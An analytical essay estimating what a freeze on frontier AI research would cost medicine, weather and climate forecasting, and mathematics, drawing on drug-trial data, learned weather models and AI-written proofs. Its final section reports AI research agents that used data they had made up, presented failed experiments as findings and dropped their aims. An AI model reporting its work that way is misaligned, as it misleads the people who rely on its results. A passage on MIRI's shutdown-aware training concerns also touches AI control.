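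Evo 2 depends on such gains. In a transformer, a sequence eight times as long needs 64 times as many comparisons. The first Evo replaced most of its attention layers with Hyena, an operation that needs less computation. Researchers had developed Hyena for language, so a strict regulator could have classed it as general research. Evo's computation grew almost in proportion to sequence length, according to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*, and it could handle 131,072 letters of DNA at once. Evo 2 handles a million. The project's code page, *Evo 2*, now lists a version with 20 billion parameters that performs as well as the one with 40 billion at twice the speed. The smaller version is close to the size that would fit under the cap.

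Regulators might also be wary of exempting large biology models, since a model that designs phages might also help someone design a pathogen. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* recounts that an earlier American order set a lower reporting threshold for models of biological sequences, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, than for other AI. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* classes ESM3 and Evo 2 as "general-purpose" in its database, alongside the leading chatbots. The MIRI report's condition concerns general cognitive capabilities, which a DNA model doesn't obviously have, but the classification shows that "specialised" has no settled meaning even within biology.

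### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development usually begins with a target, most often a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Chemists search for molecules that bind to it and then modify the best ones to make them potent, safe and easy to absorb. Tests in cells and animals follow. Phase 1 trials check safety in a small group of people, phase 2 trials look for the first signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Regulators then review the results.

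Drug development takes roughly 10 to 15 years and costs more than $2 billion per approved drug, according to Goldman Sachs figures cited in the newsletter post *Must AI cure cancer?*. In a peer-reviewed study of trial outcomes, Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) estimated that 13.8% of programmes that enter phase 1 end in approval, but only 3.4% of those for cancer.

AI helps most before clinical trials, when it can rank targets, predict how a molecule will bind, suggest chemical changes and flag likely toxicity. Goldman Sachs, a bank that advises investors, projects that AI could shorten drug development by about three years, half of that in the discovery phase and much of the rest through quicker recruitment and data analysis in trials. Even if that is right, development would still take at least seven years, because researchers have to observe how patients fare over time. Testing whether a drug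 prevents heart attacks over five years, for example, takes about five years of observation.

A higher success rate would matter more than the time saved. Goldman Sachs examined roughly 100 drug candidates that companies had developed with AI and put their overall success rate at about 10%, against 6% historically. That difference could be due to chance. If both figures were simple counts out of 100, a true success rate of 6% would still produce ten or more successes about 8% of the time. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), a peer-reviewed count, found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed phase 2, which is close to the historical average, though very few had reached that phase.

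This pattern makes sense if AI has become good at designing safe, drug-like molecules but not yet at choosing the right target. A well-designed drug still won't work if it blocks the wrong protein, and such mistakes about a disease's biology usually show up in Phase 2.

Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, tests both abilities, because AI helped choose its target and design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. In a phase 2a trial published in 2025, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. By the end, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The groups had fewer than 20 patients each and their ranges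 of uncertainty overlapped, so the result justifies a larger trial but doesn't establish that the drug works or show whether it affects survival.

### The dispute over curing cancer

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years, with what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, contrasts this with the approach of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis is talking about specialised tools such as AlphaFold, while Amodei relies on models that train better models until one can solve nearly any problem. A freeze would stop Amodei's approach altogether but only slow Hassabis's.

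Emilia Javorsky disputes Amodei's claim in her essay "How AI Can and Can't Cure Cancer". She is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she argued that medicine doesn't lack intelligence. By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and now doubles every 73 days, yet the number of new treatments has stayed about the same. There are already more scientists than laboratories can equip.

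She also distinguishes biology from fields such as mathematics and physics, where a model can reason from known rules. A model of cancer has to learn from measurements, and in many cases nobody has made them. Cancer varies between patients, within a single tumour and over time. AI does well at reading mammograms because hospitals hold large collections of images with confirmed diagnoses.

Her last argument is about money. She puts spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure at more than $540 billion in 2026, against $7.2 billion for America's National Cancer Institute, while venture funding for biotechnology is at a ten-year low. If a freeze redirected even a small part of that money to laboratories and trials, patients might benefit. But investors fund AI because they expect to profit from it, and would not necessarily fund cancer research instead.

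Javorsky's case against Amodei is stronger than her case that medicine can do without general research. Approvals have stayed flat despite a large increase in published papers, which suggests that something other than knowledge is holding medicine back. But having more papers doesn't mean researchers can make sense of them, and a model that could predict which targets will fail in phase 2 would address one of the largest sources of waste. The specialised tools she favours also borrow heavily from general methods, as AlphaFold 2 did, and an exemption for them wouldn't protect the research that produces those methods.

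Demsas was cautiously optimistic about AI and cancer, largely because of early detection. The five-year survival rate for breast cancer is close to 100% when doctors find it before it spreads and about a third afterwards. Demsas cites the MASAI trial, in which AI support in reading mammograms contributed to a 12% reduction in cancers found between screenings. Her colleague Kelsey Piper, who expects AI to transform much else, was more sceptical about cancer. Language models excel at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but checking an answer in cancer research often requires a trial.

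Getting existing treatments to patients can matter as much as discovering new ones. Demsas's notes on the debate give the example of hepatitis C. Existing drugs cure 95% of patients who take them, but about two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment. Throughout a freeze, hospitals could keep adopting screening software, and health services could keep reaching more hepatitis patients.

Some critics of a pause argue that general-purpose agents will affect health much more than AlphaFold or any other protein model, because medical progress depends on the whole economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners also required industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. An AI that speeds up only research would meet similar obstacles, while agents that could help with manufacturing,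 logistics and administration might remove some of them.

If this is right, an exemption for specialised biology preserves the smaller part of the benefit. Some evidence already supports this. NTI reports that general coding agents have made computational biology easier to enter, and the drug company Novo Nordisk uses Anthropic's model Claude to reduce the paperwork for clinical trials. But a freeze would leave those existing models in place, and the argument about helium also applies to agents, which would still need factories, patients and time. The critics also accept that the same skills make such agents both useful and dangerous, which is why the MIRI report doesn't exempt them.

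MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* considers whether a medical AI could avoid that problem. It describes a hypothetical weak AI that would read medical papers and translate only the medical facts into a special-purpose language. Developers would train a second AI on those facts alone, so that it learned nothing about programming, human psychology or the people who might switch it off. MIRI thinks such a system might yield cures for cancer and many disorders of ageing before it showed any warning signs.

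MIRI still advises shutting down such a medical AI project. It argues that general intelligence helps solve some problems in medicine, so a system that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually become more general, whatever its training data. It also says it would trust no more than about ten people to run the project. If MIRI is right, the most useful medical models would be the first to fall outside the drug-discovery exemption in its treaty.

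### Deaths that a freeze would fail to avert

About 60 million people die each year. If the research lost to a freeze would have prevented 1% of those deaths, the freeze would result in 600,000 additional deaths a year. Nobody has measured the percentage, but it is possible to state the assumptions behind any given estimate.

Suppose that the freeze lasts 20 years, and that ordinary medical innovation, without any help from new AI methods, lowers yearly deaths by 0.5% for each year of progress. This rate is an assumption. Death rates adjusted for age have fallen faster than that in recent decades, but much of the fall came from higher incomes, sanitation and wider use of old treatments. The loss in the final year of the freeze is then

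deaths not averted = 60 million × 0.005 × s × (20 − d)

where s is the extra speed that efficiency research would have given to medical innovation, after subtracting what the exemption saves, and d is the number of years before the first of the lost research would have reached patients. In every case, s covers only what the freeze adds to the compute cap.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
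| Extra speed lost (s) | 4% | 20% | 100% |
| Delay before patients benefit (d) | 15 years | 10 years | 8 years |
| Share of deaths not averted in year 20 | 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| Deaths not averted in year 20 | 60,000 | 600,000 | 3.6 million |
| Total over 20 years | 150,000 | 3 million | 22 million |

The low case assumes that Javorsky is right about trials and data, that the exemption works as its drafters hope, and that early drug research continues to show no effect, as in Hill and Stein's data. Even this estimate may be too high if other methods or redirected money compensated for the freeze.

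In the middle case, AI raises the success rate of drug candidates by about as much as Goldman Sachs's estimate of nearly 60%. A third of that gain depends on methods the freeze would block. The delay is at the short end of today's range.

The high case assumes that efficiency research doubles the pace of medical progress. This would require general-purpose agents to take over much of the work of biologists and trial managers, the exemption to save very little, and the time from laboratory to patient to shrink by the three years that Goldman Sachs projects. Amodei's century of progress in a decade is far faster. Putting his tenfold pace into the same formula gives more than 30 million deaths a year, over half the world total. Only something close to a cure for ageing could prevent that many deaths, and trials of any such treatment would take years.

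The evidence so far fits somewhere between the low and middle cases. AlphaFold 2 was AI's largest advance in biology, and after three years it had clearly increased basic research but had not measurably changed early drug development. Because drugs take more than a decade to develop, three years is a short time, and the middle case remains reasonable. The yearly loss would keep growing in a longer freeze, reaching 1.2 million deaths a year after 30 years in the middle case.

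## Weather forecasting and climate modelling

Weather forecasters are better placed than biologists, who without AlphaFold 2 would have had to rely on slow experiments or much less accurate predictions. Forecasters had an excellent method before machine learning arrived, and it would keep improving during a freeze, so they would lose only what learned models add to it.

### Physics-based and learned models

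A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. It uses the laws of motion and thermodynamics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between cells over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a cell, so modellers approximate their average effect with simpler formulas. The leading model of this kind is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to national weather services.

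A purely learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, without equations for the movement of air. Most of these models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather, which relies on the IFS to fill the gaps between observations.

A weather forecast starts from today's atmosphere and describes particular days, usually up to two weeks ahead, so forecasters soon learn whether it was right. A climate projection describes averages and extremes decades from now, under an assumed level of greenhouse gases. Today's weather hardly affects the projection, but the model has to respond correctly to warming that nobody has yet observed.

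### How GraphCast makes a forecast

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) presented a learned model from Google DeepMind that predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier. Each state covers a grid of about a million points, which lie 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has 227 values. Five describe conditions at the surface, such as temperature and rainfall, and the rest give six quantities, including wind and humidity, at 37 heights.

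GraphCast first transfers this information to a coarser mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. To build the mesh, the developers started with a 20-sided solid and split every triangular face into four in each of six rounds. They kept the links from every round, so some links join points thousands of kilometres apart and others join neighbours about 100 kilometres apart.

The network then does 16 rounds of message passing. In each round, a small neural network computes a message along every link, and each point updates its values using the messages it receives. The long links let distant regions affect one another within a few rounds. A last step converts the result into a six-hour change on the original grid, which GraphCast adds to the current state. It then uses this prediction as the next input, and 40 six-hour steps give a ten-day forecast.

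The developers trained GraphCast on weather from 1979 to 2017 to minimise its squared error. They scored it on single six-hour steps at first and later on up to 12 in a row, to make it more accurate when working from its own imperfect forecasts. It makes a forecast in under a minute on one chip, whereas the IFS took about an hour on 11,664 processor cores to make a more detailed one. GraphCast had lower errors than the IFS's high-resolution forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and time ahead.

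GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which makes its forecasts blurry at longer range. If a storm could take either of two paths, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average, a weak storm smeared over both. Google DeepMind's later model GenCast avoids this by using diffusion to generate an ensemble of separate, sharp forecasts, whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is.

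### AIFS in daily use

ECMWF put a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that its medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based model. For rain the improvement is about 10%, which gives forecasters half a day to a day of extra warning. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) estimated that physics-based forecasting had gained about one day per decade. At that rate, the improvement in rain forecasts is equivalent to five to ten years of progress.

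The second version went live in May 2026. ECMWF (2026) reports that it also forecasts waves and snow cover more accurately than the upgraded physics-based model. In tests against buoys and satellites, *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) found errors in wave height about 10% lower, equivalent to roughly another day of warning.

The energy savings are larger than the accuracy gains. When ECMWF launched AIFS, it said the model used about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based model to make a forecast. A similar model from NOAA, the US weather agency, uses 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart for a 16-day forecast, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. NOAA's figures exclude the energy used in training, although an agency can spread that over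 every forecast it makes until the next version.

Most weather services still need their physics-based models, so they can't keep the whole saving from machine-learned forecasts. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* explains that operational learned models still depend on conventional data assimilation, which combines new observations with a physics-based forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. That dependence may weaken, as the Met Office, Britain's weather service, is testing Google's WeatherNext 3, which takes in live satellite data directly. However, the Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* still describes AI as a complement to physics.

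AIFS also has known weaknesses. It predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than the IFS but makes the storms too weak. This could be costly, since Molina and Rudik (2024) found in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* that underestimating a hurricane's wind speed led to more damage. AIFS also uses a coarser grid than the IFS (31 kilometres compared with 9), and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based model "indispensable" for fine detail. ECMWF's advisers also noticed a small decline in the skill of AIFS and several other learned models over 12 months.

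The physics-based model has also improved. Its November 2024 upgrade cut the number of large errors in ensemble forecasts of temperature and wind by about 10% in the northern mid-latitudes. Neither draft treaty would stop that kind of work, so better physics-based models would later give forecasters some of what they lost to a freeze.

### The dispute over record heat

Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast and two similar learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and found that all three underestimated how often records were broken and by how much. They concluded that such models have difficulty predicting conditions outside their training data.

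Two studies from October 2026 dispute this. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point out that Zhang and colleagues compared averages of possible outcomes with a single physical simulation. An average usually falls short of a record even when the forecaster has judged the odds correctly. Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles of forecasts for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the two AI ensembles.

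However, a statistical correction from 2005, which adjusts the physics-based ensemble for its typical errors, cut the ensemble's share of missed records to between 9 and 16%. On a score that also penalises false alarms, the correction improved three-day forecasts of heat records by 14%, compared with 21 and 24% for the AI models. Weather services routinely use such corrections, so a comparison with the uncorrected ensemble overstates the value of AI models.

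In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles up to ten days ahead and also found them better for heat and cold records. The advantage grew as temperatures went further past the old heat record, but it shrank for wind. In a separate test of older models, the ranking could reverse when the researchers changed the dataset they treated as the truth.

The scoring rule can also change which forecasts score better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that physics-based forecasts usually score better if researchers count only the extremes that happened, because these forecasts predict more of them. AI models generally score better if false alarms carry a heavy penalty. Overall, the evidence is now fairly good that AI ensembles forecast record heat at least as well as physics-based ones, though both ensemble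 studies cover only one year.

### Learned models in a warmer climate

A heat record may exceed past weather by a degree or two in one region, but a climate model has to simulate a world in which every ocean is warmer. Developers have tried two main approaches to this problem.

NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google Research, solves the equations for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for processes those equations can't resolve, such as cloud formation. The developers train the two parts together, so the network learns to correct the errors the equations would otherwise produce.

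The other approach is an emulator, a network that imitates the whole atmosphere without solving any equations of motion. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes one from the Allen Institute for AI that simulates about 1,500 years of climate in a day on a grid of roughly 100 kilometres. Researchers can therefore run thousands of simulated years to study rare events. The design guarantees that total dry air and moisture stay consistent, which prevents some impossible results.

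Past climate is a poor guide to a much warmer one because carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together over the past few decades. A network therefore can't easily learn the separate effect of each. Watt-Meyer and colleagues admit that ACE2's responses are "not entirely realistic" when the two are changed separately. A network might also infer the date from the steady rise of carbon dioxide and memorise the years in which particular events occurred.

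*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned models. Almost all were trained only on data from 1979 to 2014, and none used carbon dioxide levels as an input. Most reproduced average conditions more accurately than a conventional climate model from NOAA, although that model had not been fitted to the same data. The differences between models were larger in simulations of 2015 to 2024. NeuralGCM and several others captured the faster warming of that decade, while a version of ACE2 and two other models underestimated it.

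The researchers then raised sea temperatures everywhere by 2 °C and 4 °C. In physics-based models, this consistently warms the land more than the sea. NeuralGCM and DLESyM, a fully learned model from the University of Washington and Nvidia, did roughly the same. Two models warmed land and sea about equally. The three that had underestimated recent warming, including the ACE2 version, implausibly cooled the land. So keeping the physics seems to help, but DLESyM's result suggests it isn't necessary.

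Better training data can also help. Another version of ACE2 was trained on physics-based simulations with one, two and four times today's carbon dioxide level. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that, at three times today's level, this version reproduced the frequency of extreme rain more accurately than a coarse physics-based model. This shows that emulators can greatly extend the use of physics-based simulations once someone has run them, though not that the model can extrapolate, because three times today's level is within the range of its training data.

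### Learned weather models under a 2017 freeze

As with AlphaFold 2, we can ask which of these models' methods existed in January 2017. The table lists the main methods that came from outside weather research. ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast are two of the AI ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested.

| Model | Borrowed methods | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Message passing between linked objects | 2016 |
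| | General design for networks on graphs | 2018 |
| GenCast | Transformer | 2017 |
| | Diffusion in its modern form | 2020 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | Swin transformer, for images | 2021 |
| | Flow matching, a relative of diffusion | 2022 |
| ACE2 | Fourier neural operators, for physical equations | 2020 |
| DLESyM | U-Net, for medical images | 2015 |
| | ConvNeXt, for general images | 2022 |
| U-Cast | U-Net | 2015 |
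| | Two ways to estimate a network's uncertainty | By December 2016 |

A freeze would have blocked GenCast and ArchesWeatherGen in their present form. The effect on GraphCast is less clear, because its message passing predates the freeze and much of the later work was on simulating fluids, which a regulator might have exempted. NeuralGCM mostly combines physics with types of network that were already common. U-Cast is the most informative example, because its main parts all existed before the freeze and it still competes with a leading physics-based ensemble.

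U-Cast's developers benefited from knowing that learned forecasting works and from years of smaller improvements in training. Before 2022, researchers using similar networks had produced promising results only on coarse grids. A freeze in 2017 would therefore probably have delayed learned forecasting by a few years and made it somewhat less accurate, a smaller loss than in protein structure prediction.

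Weather researchers also do their own efficiency research. A diffusion model has to run its network many times to produce each step of a forecast. ECMWF trained its AIFS ensemble directly on a score that forecasters use to judge probabilities, so the ensemble model runs its network only once per step. ECMWF reports that Nvidia and Google have since adopted the approach. An exemption for climate and weather software would probably protect a method like this, which grew out of forecasting.

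As in biology, the exemption would not supply the general methods that the freeze left undiscovered. Diffusion reached weather forecasting only after researchers had made it work for images, and AIFS contains a transformer. An exempt weather laboratory could try to invent the next such method alone, but with far fewer people and less money.

### What the training limits would allow

Today's learned weather models are small by the standards of the draft treaties. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Each chip performs at most 275 trillion FLOP a second, so the run took no more than about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a fiftieth of the treaties' ceiling. Because chips rarely run at full speed, the actual total may well be below the reporting threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

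Weather services could also keep retraining existing models. Lam and colleagues found that adding recent years of data improved GraphCast's forecasts, and such updates may become more important as the climate changes. Even repeating GraphCast's entire original training run would stay under the drafts' limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training of old models.

The ceiling might start to matter for much finer grids. Going from 28 kilometres to 5 multiplies the number of grid points by about 31. If GraphCast's training compute rose in proportion, it would reach up to 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Hourly instead of six-hourly steps could multiply that by six, which would put it well over the ceiling. This estimate is pessimistic because developers can do most of the computation on a coarser mesh. WeatherNext 3 offers hourly forecasts on a grid of up to 5 kilometres and is only 2.4 times larger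 than its predecessor, according to dpa-AFX's *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026). But such savings come from efficiency research. A compute ceiling alone would leave weather forecasting almost unaffected for now, while freezing that research would make the ceiling more restrictive as grids became finer.

### The chip clause and kilometre-scale models

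The restriction on better AI chips may harm climate science more than the ban on algorithms does. Climate models usually have grid cells about 100 kilometres wide, far too large to simulate a thunderstorm. Modellers want cells about one kilometre wide so they can calculate large storms directly instead of approximating them. Halving the width of a cell takes roughly eight times as much computation, because there are four times as many columns of air and each time step has to be half as long.

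*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the atmosphere, ocean and land with a grid spacing of 1.25 kilometres. Running on 20,480 Nvidia GH200 chips in Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany, the model simulated 145.7 days of climate per day of computing. At that speed, a century takes about 250 days to simulate. A modest study with three emission scenarios and five century-long runs of each would occupy the machine for more than ten years.

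The GH200 is a leading AI chip, and ECMWF's *Anemoi* lists Jupiter among the computers on which European weather services can train learned models. A ban on faster AI chips would therefore also stop improvements to the hardware that runs the physics-based model, even if climate software were exempt.

The size of the loss depends on how quickly chips would otherwise improve. Climate models often spend more time moving data than calculating, so memory speed matters most. If memory speed would otherwise have doubled every four years, a 20-year freeze would prevent a 32-fold improvement, enough to cut the computing time for the simulated century from 250 days to about eight. Governments could build more machines with existing chips, but 32 times as many would be extremely expensive, and the proposal in the MIRI report would let regulators cap chip production.

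Emulators are a partial way round this. A laboratory could simulate a few decades at one-kilometre resolution and train an emulator on the results, provided the simulations covered the levels of warming the laboratory wanted to study. Regulators could also permit chips that are fast at the high-precision arithmetic many scientific codes need but slow at the low-precision arithmetic used to train AI, though neither draft contains such an exception.

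### What better forecasts are worth

In *Fatal Errors* (2023), Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine measured the value of routine temperature forecasts in the United States by comparing forecast errors with deaths over 12 years. More people died when the weather was harsher than forecast, but forecasts that were too extreme didn't save lives. They estimate that making forecasts 50% more accurate would prevent 2,200 deaths a year, and that Americans would be willing to pay $112 billion for that improvement over the rest of the century.

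Suppose a freeze prevented a further 10% improvement in forecasts, about the size of AIFS's advantage over the physics-based model. If the benefit is proportional, about 440 more Americans would die each year. Scaling by population gives roughly 10,000 deaths a year worldwide, compared with 600,000 in the middle case for medicine after 20 years of a freeze. The global figure could be several times too low, because it leaves out storms and floods, and many poorer countries start with worse forecasts. It could also be too high, because physics-based models would keep improving and poorer countries often lack ways to get warnings to people.

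Nobody has a comparable estimate for climate projections. They are valuable because they inform decisions such as how high to build a sea wall, and mistakes in those decisions may take decades to show. If kilometre-scale models would substantially change those decisions, the chip clause could cost more than all the lost improvements in weather forecasting.

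## Mathematics and research done by general-purpose models

An exemption for specialised AI would protect much of the work of weather services, since their models serve a single purpose, but it would do far less for scientists who rely on general-purpose models. Mathematics is a good field for studying that loss because these models have improved at it very quickly and computers can check many of their proofs.

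The MIRI report exempts only work that doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. A developer who sought an exemption for a model that only proves theorems might not get one, because it is hard to make a model much better at mathematical reasoning without making it better at reasoning in general.

### From known answers to open problems

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main list of Erdős problems, had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI's most immediate use in his field was speeding up chores such as literature searches.

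Models of that generation also scored poorly on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems with known answers. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to 28 of the problems.

Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that by June 2026 the best model could solve six or seven of ten research-level questions in another test, First Proof. That autumn, OpenAI said it had expanded its evaluations on open problems because scores on its existing maths benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show further progress.

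### Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems

AI companies rarely disclose how many attempts each success took. To get a fairer measure, Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick the Erdős problems he considered most interesting and difficult. He chose 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

Epoch AI states each problem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. An attempt succeeds only if a separate program confirms that the model has proved or disproved the exact statement.

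Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports test results for five models. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, solved two problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which raised its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed.

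The test probably understates what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem in 18 pages, the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

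### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a newer model that it still had not released at the end of November. They cover 372 families of related results. The most striking claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a person who had proved the Riemann result would win a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

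OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family settles one problem, the success rate is roughly 9%, but this is imprecise because OpenAI published the results it considered significant and some of those may be wrong.

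Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland would treat that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).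 The company revised another 14 to fix problems including faulty proofs and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The three withdrawals are weak evidence of the final error rate, because careful review of a major proof can take months or years. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and a few to contain serious errors.

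A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when the fluid starts out moving smoothly. OpenAI concluded that they can, and included a Lean version of its proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper contain different arguments, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code is a valid solution.

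OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released the model's work on two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of a long-held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third is a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, makes mathematical sense. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists reviews it, so outsiders can't yet judge it.

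### What the proofs have taught mathematicians

A correct proof is much more useful if people can learn from it. The Navier–Stokes manuscript is 166 pages long. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own work, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that for now it "doesn't teach us much", but he thinks it could help the field after a thorough rewrite. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the October papers as AI junk that he would have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him, while Hector Pasten of Chile's Pontifical Catholic University thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

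In CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, Tao compared the Navier–Stokes result to skipping from the first ten minutes of a film to the last ten, which resolves the plot but leaves out most of what made the film worth watching. If he is right, counting solved problems overstates what mathematics would lose under a freeze, at least until people have worked through the proofs.

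People might also have found some of these answers themselves before long. Mathematicians sensed they were close to solving Navier–Stokes, and Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, said everyone expected it to be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes how Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic made a breakthrough in August, after working on related equations for almost a year with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They could have continued using those tools under a freeze.

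Credit is also disputed. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into Codex. OpenAI says its agents never saw their work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. If the drafts did help, some of the credit belongs to Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were working with older models, and the newer model added less than it seems.

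### Research without a checkable answer

Most scientific work doesn't end in a proof that a computer can check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, so an agent couldn't look up the findings. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full access to the web. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

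The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall and clearly rejected both. The agents had sensible ideas, similar to those in the original papers, but tested them on small datasets, some of which they had made up. When the tests failed, they presented the failures as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws along the way, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

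Two papers is a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had nearly all the same problems, so they were not limited to one system. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

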